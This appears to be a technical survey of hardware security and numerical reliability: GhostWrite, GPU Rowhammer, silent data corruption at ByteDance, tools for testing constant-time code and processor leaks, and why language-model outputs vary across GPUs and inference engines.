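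The only known way to stop GhostWrite is to disable the vector extension, which Linux has done automatically on affected chips since version 6.14. Tom's Hardware reports that this turns off roughly half of the processor's instruction set and that the researchers measured overheads of up to 77%. Programs that use few vector instructions presumably lose much less. In their 2026 conference talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, Thomas and Gerlach blame vendors for shipping undocumented extensions without properly validating them. They argue that RISC-V's specification provides strong security features but that commercial chips do not make good use of them.

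### Rowhammer on different memory chips

Programs can also corrupt memory that they have no permission to write. DRAM, the main memory of most computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row at regular intervals. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, it can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's conference slides for *GPUHammer*, attackers have used Rowhammer on ordinary computers to alter page tables and gain control of the operating system.

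Memory makers and system designers use two main defences:

- With target row refresh, the memory looks for rows that a program accesses unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker may get past it by accessing many rows in a suitable pattern.
- Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each word of data. A typical code can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. If more bits flip in the same word, the error may go unnoticed.

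A failure to flip bits in one type of memory is weak evidence about whether bits can be flipped in another. An attacker has to find out which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, access those rows fast enough, and use a pattern that gets past target row refresh. All three steps are different on a GPU. NVIDIA does not publish how its GPUs assign addresses to rows. GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, takes longer to access than a CPU's memory and is refreshed more often. Its makers also keep their defences secret. An attack designed for a CPU's memory could therefore fail on a GPU even if the GPU's memory cells were just as easy to disturb.

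*GPUHammer* (2025) worked out the row layout of NVIDIA GPUs and found faster ways to access the memory. The attack was the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, but it succeeded on only one of these three models:

| GPU | Memory | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A6000 | GDDR6 | up to 8, across 4 memory banks |
| NVIDIA RTX 3080 | GDDR6 | none |
| NVIDIA A100 | HBM (stacked memory) | none |

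The A6000 and RTX 3080 results differ even though both cards use GDDR6. The cause could be the memory's manufacturer, variation between individual chips, or temperature. GPU memory is soldered to the card, so researchers must buy a whole card for each new sample, and they have tested few cards. The two negative results are therefore weak evidence that other RTX 3080s or A100s are safe.

In tests of the attack on image-recognition models, a single bit flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to SecurityWeek. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet test would also be right 0.1% of the time.

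The way computers store fractional numbers explains how one bit can matter so much. A 16-bit floating-point number normally has the value

±1.f × 2^(e − 15),

where f is a 10-bit fraction and e is a 5-bit exponent. If the highest bit of e flips from 0 to 1, e increases by 16 and the number becomes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times larger. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which can overwhelm every sum that includes it.

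NVIDIA confirmed the findings and referred customers to its system-level ECC. AMD says in its *GPUHammer* bulletin that it also supports ECC for GDDR6 and that ECC would correct or report bit flips caused by Rowhammer. A GPU's protection therefore depends on which memory chips it has and whether ECC is switched on.

### GPUs that calculate wrongly

ECC only checks whether stored data has changed, so it won't detect the error if a processor adds two numbers incorrectly and stores the wrong sum. Engineers call this kind of undetected error silent data corruption.

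In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs with such defects from the clusters ByteDance uses to train language models. They compared each one with healthy GPUs doing the same calculation. To rule out ordinary rounding differences, they fixed the order of operations so that healthy GPUs gave results identical to the last bit.

The defects varied between GPUs. The table shows how four of the defective GPUs performed on matrix multiplication in different number formats. FP64 is 64-bit floating point, BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats, and INT8 is 8-bit integers.

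| GPU | FP64 | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |

All four would have passed a matrix test in either of the 16-bit formats that AI models use for much of their work. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the circuits for FP32 and FP64 fail more often because they are larger and more complex.

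Whether a defective GPU gives wrong results can also depend on the input values. In a separate experiment with three defective GPUs, two gave wrong FP32 results for every range of inputs, while the third failed only for certain ranges, with errors smaller than 0.001. Errors this small can disappear in later calculations or slowly distort the model without anyone noticing.

Some errors break a program's own safety checks. In one training job, the code divided each token number by the size of the vocabulary and kept the remainder, which should always be a valid position in the vocabulary table. A defective GPU computed the wrong remainder, so the program tried to read outside the table and crashed. Linux's `array_index_nospec()` also relies on arithmetic to keep an index in range, so a processor with a similar defect could defeat it.

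#### Why stress tests miss defective GPUs

Data centres usually look for defective GPUs with diagnostic tools and stress tests, such as long series of matrix multiplications. These found only a minority of the confirmed defective GPUs at ByteDance:

| Test | Share of confirmed defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |

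The tests often lacked the operations and data that triggered the fault. Some GPUs also produced wrong results only very rarely. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training work that had first raised an alarm, the share of repetitions with a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. No stress test of practical length would reliably catch the rarest errors.

Testing hardware on arrival also cannot find defects that develop later. Testing before deployment found only 25% of the confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds gave no warning. So a GPU can lose a property it had when engineers tested it, even if the software stays the same.

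ByteDance now uses a system called SDCHunter to find defective GPUs by repeating the work that went wrong:

1. When training behaves strangely, SDCHunter goes back to a saved checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves.
2. Both halves run the same training steps on the same data. SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. If these differ and it is unclear which half is right, a third group of healthy machines runs the steps too.
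3. Engineers remove the suspect group and resume training on the other machines.
4. SDCHunter then compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer to find the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.

The comparison in the second step adds less than 4% to the running time. Before SDCHunter, engineers could spend days or weeks on such faults because they looked like software bugs. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. Six showed sudden jumps in the training loss (the measure of the model's error) at different points, while the other four were normal.

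SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs when Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it caught 100% of the confirmed cases, but this figure is not very informative, since many of those cases were probably confirmed because SDCHunter found them. When they deliberately changed values during training, it caught 91%. SDCHunter also acts only after a visible problem, so it could miss a defect that never causes one. Constant checking might not solve this. Recording every intermediate result is extremely slow, and the error rates of two defective GPUs fell when Zheng and colleagues monitored them heavily, which suggests that monitoring can hide a fault.

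These defects are rare on any one GPU but occur regularly in large clusters. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta report that, on 16,000 GPUs, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption in GPUs accounted for roughly 1.4% of the failures. That works out to about one case every eight days. Google has reported a case every one to two weeks in clusters of its own AI chips.

The consequences also depend on the model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (IEEE Micro) compared training on defective and healthy hardware and found that the damage was closely related to how stable the training was. Lei, Zheng and colleagues developed AEGIS, which checks for corruption during training to catch faults earlier (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*).

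## How to test compiled code and processors for the protected property

SDCHunter finds defective GPUs by comparing results. To find a key leak, a tester instead has to compare what an observer could measure when the program runs with different secrets. Some methods look for these differences in the binary, others in the running time or the processor itself.

### Checking the binary

The simplest method is to compare traces of branches and memory addresses from runs that differ only in the secret. The first difference between two traces shows which instruction leaks. Schneider and colleagues used eight runs per target, and Geimer and Maurice used 16.

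Identical traces are weaker evidence than differing ones. If a program takes an unusual path for a fraction p of secrets, the chance that n random secrets all take the same path is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with 16 runs therefore misses a branch on one random key bit only about once in 33,000 tests, but it misses a path taken for one secret in a thousand 98% of the time.

ctgrind avoids this problem by tracking the secret itself. It builds on Valgrind, whose Memcheck tool warns programmers when a branch or a memory address depends on memory that the program never initialised. In 2010 the engineer Adam Langley realised that this is almost exactly the test that constant-time code needs. The tester marks the key as undefined and runs the program. Memcheck follows the undefined bits through every copy and calculation, and warns if any of them reaches a branch condition or an address. TIMECOP automates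 the procedure for the many cryptographic implementations in the SUPERCOP benchmark collection.

If Memcheck tracks the bits correctly and gives no warning, every other key would have led to the same branches and addresses for that public input. The run doesn't test code that only other public inputs would reach. Unmodified Memcheck also doesn't warn about undefined operands in a division, so it would have missed the ML-KEM code that divides by 3329. Some of its warnings are harmless, for example when a signature scheme discards a candidate and starts again without revealing anything useful. The programmer has to mark the values that trigger these warnings as public by hand, and a mistake can hide a real leak.

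### Proving that a binary is constant-time

Relational symbolic execution can cover all public inputs of a given length as well as all secrets. *Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2022) describes a tool that takes an x86 or Arm executable, a list of its secret inputs and a starting state of memory. The tool runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and analyzes two executions together, which have the same public inputs but whose secrets may differ. At each branch and memory access, it uses a constraint solver to check whether the two executions could diverge.

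For example, let `x` be secret and `y` public:

```c
if (y != 0) return 0;
return tab[x];
```

At the branch, the solver looks for two executions with the same `y` in which the condition is true in one and false in the other. There are none, so the branch is safe. At the table lookup, it finds that `x` could be 0 in one execution and 1 in the other, and returns these values as a counterexample that a developer can check.

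The solver is slow, so Binsec/Rel does not query it about values that cannot depend on a secret. Identifying these values is hard in a binary, because the analysis treats memory as one large array, and a single stored secret makes the whole array differ between the two executions. Daniel and colleagues added a way to track which parts of memory depend on secrets. On an implementation of the Curve25519 key exchange, two older methods each explored fewer than 14,000 instructions before timing out after an hour. Binsec/Rel explored 10 million and finished the proof in under 20 minutes.

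An earlier version of the paper, *Binsec/Rel* (2019), reports proofs for 296 binaries and violations in all 42 samples from studies of known bugs. Two of the violations were in sorting functions that another tool had verified in LLVM's intermediate representation. The back end introduced a branch after that stage. The method can also check whether a program erases its secrets. Daniel and colleagues tested 17 ways of wiping memory in 1,156 binaries. Dedicated functions such as `memset_s` worked in every configuration they tried.

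The proofs are bounded, meaning they hold only up to a certain length of execution. In cryptographic code, fixing the input length usually fixes the number of loop iterations, so the tool can explore every path for that length. A proof for one message length does not cover another. By default, the tool ignores instructions whose duration depends on their operands. A tester can add them, but which instructions to add depends on the processor.

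#### Adding speculative execution

As described so far, all three methods follow only paths that the program really takes, so they can pass code that leaks during speculative execution. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A program stores a secret in an array, overwrites the array with public data in a loop, reads back the element that held the secret and uses it as an address. That address is public on the real path, but if the processor wrongly predicts that the loop ends immediately, it reads the secret and uses that as the address.

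Arranz-Olmos and colleagues rewrite the program so that it takes a list of the processor's predictions as an extra input. At each branch, the rewritten program follows the next prediction in the list instead of the condition. They prove that the original program is safe against Spectre v1 in their model if and only if the rewritten one is constant-time in the ordinary sense. Existing tools can then check the rewritten program for that property. With ctgrind, the tester tries random predictions, which can expose a leak but cannot rule one out. Binsec/Rel can treat the predictions as symbolic values.

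The result still depends on which kinds of speculation the model includes. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that leaks only if the processor lets a load run ahead of an earlier store and also mispredicts a branch. A tool that models the two separately misses the leak. The paper's tool, Spectector, can combine models of different mechanisms. It assumes the worst case, that the processor mispredicts every time, so its proofs do not depend on the undocumented details of a particular predictor. But they do not cover a new chip that speculates in a way nobody has modelled.

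### Measuring the running time

Another approach is to run the program on the target machine and time it. The tool dudect takes a compiled function and two classes of inputs, typically one fixed input and many random ones. It runs the function on inputs from both classes in random order, counts the cycles, and applies Welch's t-test to decide whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain:

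t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each class, m is the average time, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs. Testers commonly treat a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of a leak. If there is no leak, fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests with many runs would cross this threshold by chance.

If both classes have the same n and s and their true averages differ by d cycles, the expected t reaches a given value when

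n = 2(ts/d)².

If the difference is 2 cycles and the standard deviation is 50, reaching a t of 4.5 takes 2 × (4.5 × 50/2)² ≈ 25,000 runs per class. With a standard deviation of 500, it takes about 2.5 million. At these sample sizes, the test detects the leak only about half the time, because random error is as likely to push t below the threshold as above it. With a standard deviation of 50, about 53,000 runs per class would raise the chance of detection to 98%.

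Suppose a tester makes 25,000 runs per class on a quiet microcontroller and repeats the test on a noisy phone where the standard deviation is 500 cycles. The same 2-cycle leak now gives an expected t of only 0.45, so the phone will almost certainly pass. Passing is weak evidence that the phone is safe, since an attacker may be able to collect far more measurements. The attack on ML-KEM on the Cortex-A55 used almost 37 million. A clean result is much more informative if the tester also states the smallest difference the test could have detected.

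Because dudect needs no model of the processor, its measurements include the time taken by a slow division even if no one has listed division as a timing risk. However, it tests only the chosen inputs, and random inputs would rarely produce the pointer-like values that Apple's prefetcher reacts to. It can also miss leaks through the cache that don't change a program's total running time.

### Specifying what a processor may leak

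Tools that analyse binaries assume that an observer learns only certain things, such as branches and addresses. A hardware-software contract makes this assumption explicit by specifying which observations a chip may leak. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for writing such contracts.

Let C(P, a) be the contract trace, the list of observations that the contract allows when program P runs on data a. Let H(P, a, u) be the hardware trace, which is what an attacker actually measures when the caches and predictors start in state u. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program P, all data a and b, and every state u,

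C(P, a) = C(P, b) implies H(P, a, u) = H(P, b, u).

Reineke (2026) illustrates this in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* with a small processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else. A contract that reveals the divisor of every division is sound for this chip. Revealing only the number being divided is not enough, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 then look the same under the contract but take 1 and 32 cycles.

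If a binary's contract trace does not depend on its secrets, then an attacker's measurements on any processor that satisfies the contract do not depend on the secrets either. One proof about the binary therefore covers every such processor, and when the processor changes, only the new processor needs to be checked against the contract.

That check is hard. Researchers have proved that some small open RISC-V cores, such as Ibex, satisfy a contract. But Reineke notes that the techniques do not yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are usually secret. The vendors' lists of constant-time instructions (Arm's DIT, Intel's DOIT and RISC-V's Zkt) resemble contracts, but they do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation. Expressing their guarantees precisely as contracts is an open problem.

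### Searching a processor for violations

If nobody can prove that a chip satisfies a contract, a tester can look for a counterexample: one program and two inputs that the contract treats as equal but the chip does not. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, automated this search under the name model-based relational testing. The input is a contract and an ordinary computer with the chip under test. Revizor then works as follows:

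1. It generates a short random program. The program has no loops, uses only four registers and keeps its memory accesses within one or two pages.
2. It generates random inputs with little variety, so that several are likely to have the same contract trace.
3. It runs the program on each input in an emulator that records what the contract allows an attacker to see. If the contract allows leaks after a mispredicted branch, the emulator also follows the wrong path for a while and then goes back.
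4. It runs the same program and inputs on the real chip and uses a cache attack such as Prime+Probe to find out which parts of the cache the program touched. It repeats each measurement 50 times and discards traces that appear only once.
5. It groups the inputs by contract trace and compares the hardware traces within each group. If two differ, it swaps the two inputs in the test sequence to rule out that earlier runs caused the difference.
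6. If it finds no violation, it gradually moves on to longer programs and more inputs. If it finds one, it removes instructions until only those needed for the leak remain.

Suppose a program reads `array1[x]` and then, if `y` is less than 10, reads `array2[y]`. The arrays start at addresses 1000 and 2000, and each element takes up one address. With `x` = 10, the inputs `y` = 20 and `y` = 30 both skip the second read. If the contract trace includes only the addresses on the real path, it is 1010 for both inputs. A chip that mispredicts the branch touches 1010 and 2020 for one input and 1010 and 2030 for the other, so it violates the contract. A contract that allows leaks after mispredicted branches also includes the second address in the trace, so the two inputs fall into different groups and Revizor does not report them.

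Testers can therefore widen the contract to filter out the leaks they already know about. Oleksenko and colleagues did this on two Intel processors, running each test for 24 hours or until the first violation:

| Processor | Instructions tested | Speculative leaks the contract allowed | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake, v4 fix off | arithmetic | none | none found |
| Skylake, v4 fix off | arithmetic, memory | none | Spectre v4 |
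| Skylake, v4 fix on | arithmetic, memory, division | none | none found |
| Skylake, v4 fix on | arithmetic, memory, branches | none | Spectre v1 |
| Skylake, v4 fix on | arithmetic, memory, branches | after mispredicted branches | none found |
| Skylake, v4 fix on | arithmetic, memory, branches, division | after mispredicted branches | new variant of Spectre v1 |
| Skylake, with microcode assists | arithmetic, memory | after mispredicted branches and skipped stores | MDS |
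| Coffee Lake, with microcode assists | arithmetic, memory | after mispredicted branches and skipped stores | LVI-Null |

Microcode assists are internal routines that the processor runs for complicated operations. MDS leaks data from the processor's internal buffers. The Coffee Lake chip had a hardware fix for MDS, but it had a different leak under the same contract, LVI-Null, in which a load briefly returns a false zero. Some proposed defences assume that a store leaves the cache unchanged until the store retires. Tests with Revizor also showed that this assumption is false on Coffee Lake.

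A clean result from Revizor does not prove that a processor is free of leaks, because the tool tries a tiny fraction of all programs and cannot measure how much of the processor's secret design it has exercised. Oleksenko and colleagues turned off the prefetchers in these experiments to reduce noise, so the tests could not have found a prefetcher leak like Apple's. They also left out shifts and some other instructions because the emulator handled them incorrectly.

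### Testing the boundaries between programs

The original Revizor ran each test entirely inside the kernel, so it could not check whether one program's data leaked to another. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended it to virtual machines, the kernel and user processes. The tester writes a template that sets the running order, for example the host, then the victim's virtual machine, then the attacker's, and Revizor fills each part with random instructions. The contract allows the attacker to learn the victim's memory addresses and branches but nothing about its data. Addresses and branches are allowed because operating systems generally do not hide them.

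Switching between virtual machines runs microcode that adds noise to the measurements, so identical inputs can give different traces. The new version therefore compares the distributions of many traces with a chi-squared test. It starts with 15 measurements per input and takes up to 320 if the distributions seem to differ.

The team tested three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days, with nearly 30 million programs. They found four new leaks:

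| Leak | What the attacker learns | Affected chips among the six | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36357 | data that another virtual machine has in the cache, bit by bit | AMD Zen 4 | AMD released mitigations |
| CVE-2024-36350 | data from roughly the last 32 stores, including the kernel's | AMD Zen 4 | AMD released mitigations |
| CVE-2024-36349 | a register that usually holds the processor's ID number | Intel Kaby Lake R, Coffee Lake and Raptor Cove, AMD Zen 1 | no fix planned |
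| CVE-2024-36348 | part of a register with processor settings | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | no fix planned |

The first two are serious, and neither appeared on AMD's older Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors. The other two reveal little, but they contradict AMD's claim that its processors did not have this type of flaw.

To test a fix with the same setup, the tester adds it to the template just before the switch to the attacker and repeats the test that found the leak. Intel recommends two instructions as defences against MDS, VERW and an explicit flush of the first-level data cache, and both worked. WBINVD, which also flushes caches, did not stop the leak. For a leak through the divider on AMD chips, the tool showed that an early Linux patch was ineffective. Reviewers had caught that mistake only shortly before the patch would have gone into the kernel. Marking the kernel's pages as invalid was not enough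 to stop Meltdown, which lets a program read kernel memory. Removing the pages from the page tables stopped Meltdown but left an MDS leak, which disappeared only when the team added VERW.

Only two of the violations reported in the campaign were false alarms. When the team repeated the successful tests with different random seeds, Revizor found 85% of the violations within an hour but missed the leak in 4% of the repeats. So a single run can miss a leak that the tool can find. Revizor also reported violations on the Zen 1 machine that AMD could not reproduce on a processor with an equivalent design, microcode, firmware and operating system.

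The tests ran only on x86 and did not cover shared memory or attacks that train the branch predictor across a boundary, such as Spectre v2. Similar tools exist for other instruction sets, and Reineke reports that one of them, Scam-V, led to the discovery of a speculative leak in Arm's Cortex-A53. But a test program often cannot be reused on another chip without changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that the assumptions, the measurement method and the threshold for a positive result may all have to change. Their AI agents identified the correct property in 83% of attempts on a simulated RISC-V processor with hidden settings.

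### Comparing chips with each other

Revizor looks for side channels and assumes that instructions otherwise behave as specified, so it would not find an undocumented instruction that breaks memory isolation directly. RISCover, the tool used to discover GhostWrite, looks for such instructions through differential testing. It runs the same instruction sequences on several RISC-V chips and reports any sequence whose results differ.

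The method needs no source code, model of the processor or special hardware. It runs as an ordinary Linux program, so an unprivileged attacker could trigger any flaw it finds. Thomas and colleagues applied it to eight processors from three vendors. They found GhostWrite, three flaws that halt the processor, and misaligned stores of zero that silently corrupted data. They report that the method is orders of magnitude faster than methods that simulate a chip's design.

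When two chips give different results, someone still has to work out which one is wrong, or whether both behaviors are allowed. The method also misses any flaw shared by every chip in the comparison, which is a real risk when several come from the same vendor. The search is incomplete too, because a 32-bit RISC-V instruction has about a billion possible encodings, so there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of just two instructions. Because the method compares results, it does not detect leaks through timing.

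### The rules for aviation software

DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for certifying airborne software, has rules on which tests to repeat when the stack changes. If a new compiler or new compiler options produce different object code, developers should not reuse test results from the old object code, and their code coverage measurements may no longer be valid. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also verify any code the compiler added that they cannot trace to a source statement.

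If the processor changes, developers have to analyse which parts of the software the change affects. They cannot reuse earlier results about the interface between hardware and software. They must rerun the hardware/software integration tests, repeat the compatibility reviews and add new tests where necessary. These tests check for faults such as wrong outputs and missed deadlines, so software that has to keep a key secret also needs side-channel tests.

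## Why one model computes different outputs on different inference stacks

When a company moves an AI model to another GPU or inference engine, the weights stay the same but the code that does the arithmetic changes. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. Under greedy decoding, the engine always takes the token with the highest score, so with exact arithmetic every correct stack would produce the same text. Real stacks often don't, mainly because processors round numbers as they add them.

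### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that stores only seven fraction bits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, but

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

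Mathematicians call an operation associative if the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition is not associative in any format, though formats with more fraction bits make smaller errors:

| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 256 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 2 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.25 |
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.00003 |

A program in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. A matrix multiplication in a language model adds thousands of products for every number it outputs. Many kernels do these additions in FP32 and round only the total to 16 bits. This makes the error much smaller, but a tiny difference in the FP32 total can still change the rounded result.

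### What changes the order

The type of GPU affects the order in which numbers are added, because numerical libraries have different kernels for different chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, computed the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.9999999403953552 and an H100 returned 0.9999990463256836. The A100's result is the closest FP32 number below 1, and the H100's is 16 FP32 steps below 1. The software had picked a different kernel for each GPU, and the two kernels grouped the additions differently.

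The batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together, can also affect the model's output. To multiply two matrices, a GPU divides the output matrix into tiles and normally gives each tile to one core, which does all the additions for that tile. If the output matrix has 1,024 rows and columns and each tile has 128, there are only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The library may then split each sum between several cores and add their partial sums at the end. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. Smaller batches produce smaller output matrices, so the library is more likely to split their sums. The result for one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

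Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. In exact arithmetic, the other rows would make no difference. This is an extreme case, because the products are as large as a million and mostly cancel each other out. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests are in the batch. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), batch-invariant kernels remove the variation on one type of GPU but still depend on the GPU's architecture.

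An inference engine that receives exactly the same batch again will normally repeat its output. A user sees varying results because the other requests in the batch keep changing, and this would also happen on a CPU or one of Google's TPUs. A popular explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. Some GPU operations do work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual kernels for running a language model avoid them. When the company repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

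Prefix caching is another source of variation. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to the model, so engines save the intermediate results for that text and reuse them. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces instead of all at once, which changes how the kernels group their sums. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores depending on whether an earlier request started the same way. Splitting a model over several GPUs also changes the grouping, because each GPU computes part of a sum and the engine combines the parts.

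### When a rounding difference changes a token

Suppose that token a has the highest score on one stack and token b is any other token. Call their scores s(a) and s(b), and suppose that moving to another stack changes each score by at most e. In the worst case, a loses e and b gains e, so on the new stack

new s(a) − new s(b) ≥ (s(a) − e) − (s(b) + e) = s(a) − s(b) − 2e.

If token a leads by more than 2e, the right-hand side is positive and a remains the top token. A lead of 2e or less allows the top token to change but does not guarantee it, since both scores may move in the same direction.

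*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model answered the same question twice in BF16 and the answers diverged at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two words' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" scored about 0.125 higher than "have" in the first run, and their scores were almost equal in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step would account for the whole change.

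After such a change, the outputs differ by more than a rounding error. The model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so the two runs continue from different texts and may take different approaches to the problem, though they can still reach the same answer.

The chance of at least one change grows with the length of the output. If each token has an independent chance p of changing, the chance that at least one of n tokens changes is

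1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of differing between two stacks, the chance that the outputs diverge somewhere is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 tokens and over 99.99% for 10,000. Independence is a crude assumption, because close scores between candidate tokens are more common in some passages than in others. But the calculation shows why reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer, are more likely to diverge somewhere.

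### One engine on different GPUs

In the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how far outputs diverge when the engine stays the same and the hardware changes. They ran four models in vLLM on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across these configurations with greedy decoding. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500.

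| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

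The paper's summary describes the largest result as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger. But each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The MATH500 results are a better guide to the typical size of the effect, which is about one or two points in BF16.

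The texts varied much more than the scores. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 120 and 210 for the two other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging answers to over 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, but to only 2.2% in FP32. The few FP32 answers that diverged usually did so much later in the text. This fits the condition for a changed token, because FP32's 16 additional fraction bits make e much smaller, so far fewer tokens have a lead below 2e. FP16 was usually, but not always, better than BF16, as the table shows.

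The probability of the top token also tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. It varied more with small batches than with large ones, which Yuan and colleagues found counterintuitive. They attribute rounding differences partly to thread scheduling, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab disputes. Their measurements are valid either way because they compare only the outputs.

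Accuracy still varies across configurations under random sampling, where the engine draws each token according to its probability instead of always taking the top one. Evaluators then average accuracy over several answers to each problem. With 16 answers per AIME'24 problem, the two reasoning models' average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.7 points across six combinations of GPU count and batch size. With 64 answers, it fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Averaging over more answers reduces the variation because sampled runs that have diverged are in effect separate random samples.

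Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters on two types of GPU, so larger models and other accelerators may behave differently.

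### Different engines on one GPU

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama on the same hardware, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. They repeated every test with 12 random seeds, using one H100, FP16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. They also converted the prompts to each model's chat format themselves, so that no engine would apply its own version.

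The largest gap, 16.6 percentage points, appeared on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.47% of them with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. The table shows accuracy in percent, including a repeat on a different GPU.

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, H100 | The same model, L40 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | 84.23 |
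| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 84.15 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | 84.23 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | 83.85 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | 84.53 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | 74.30 |

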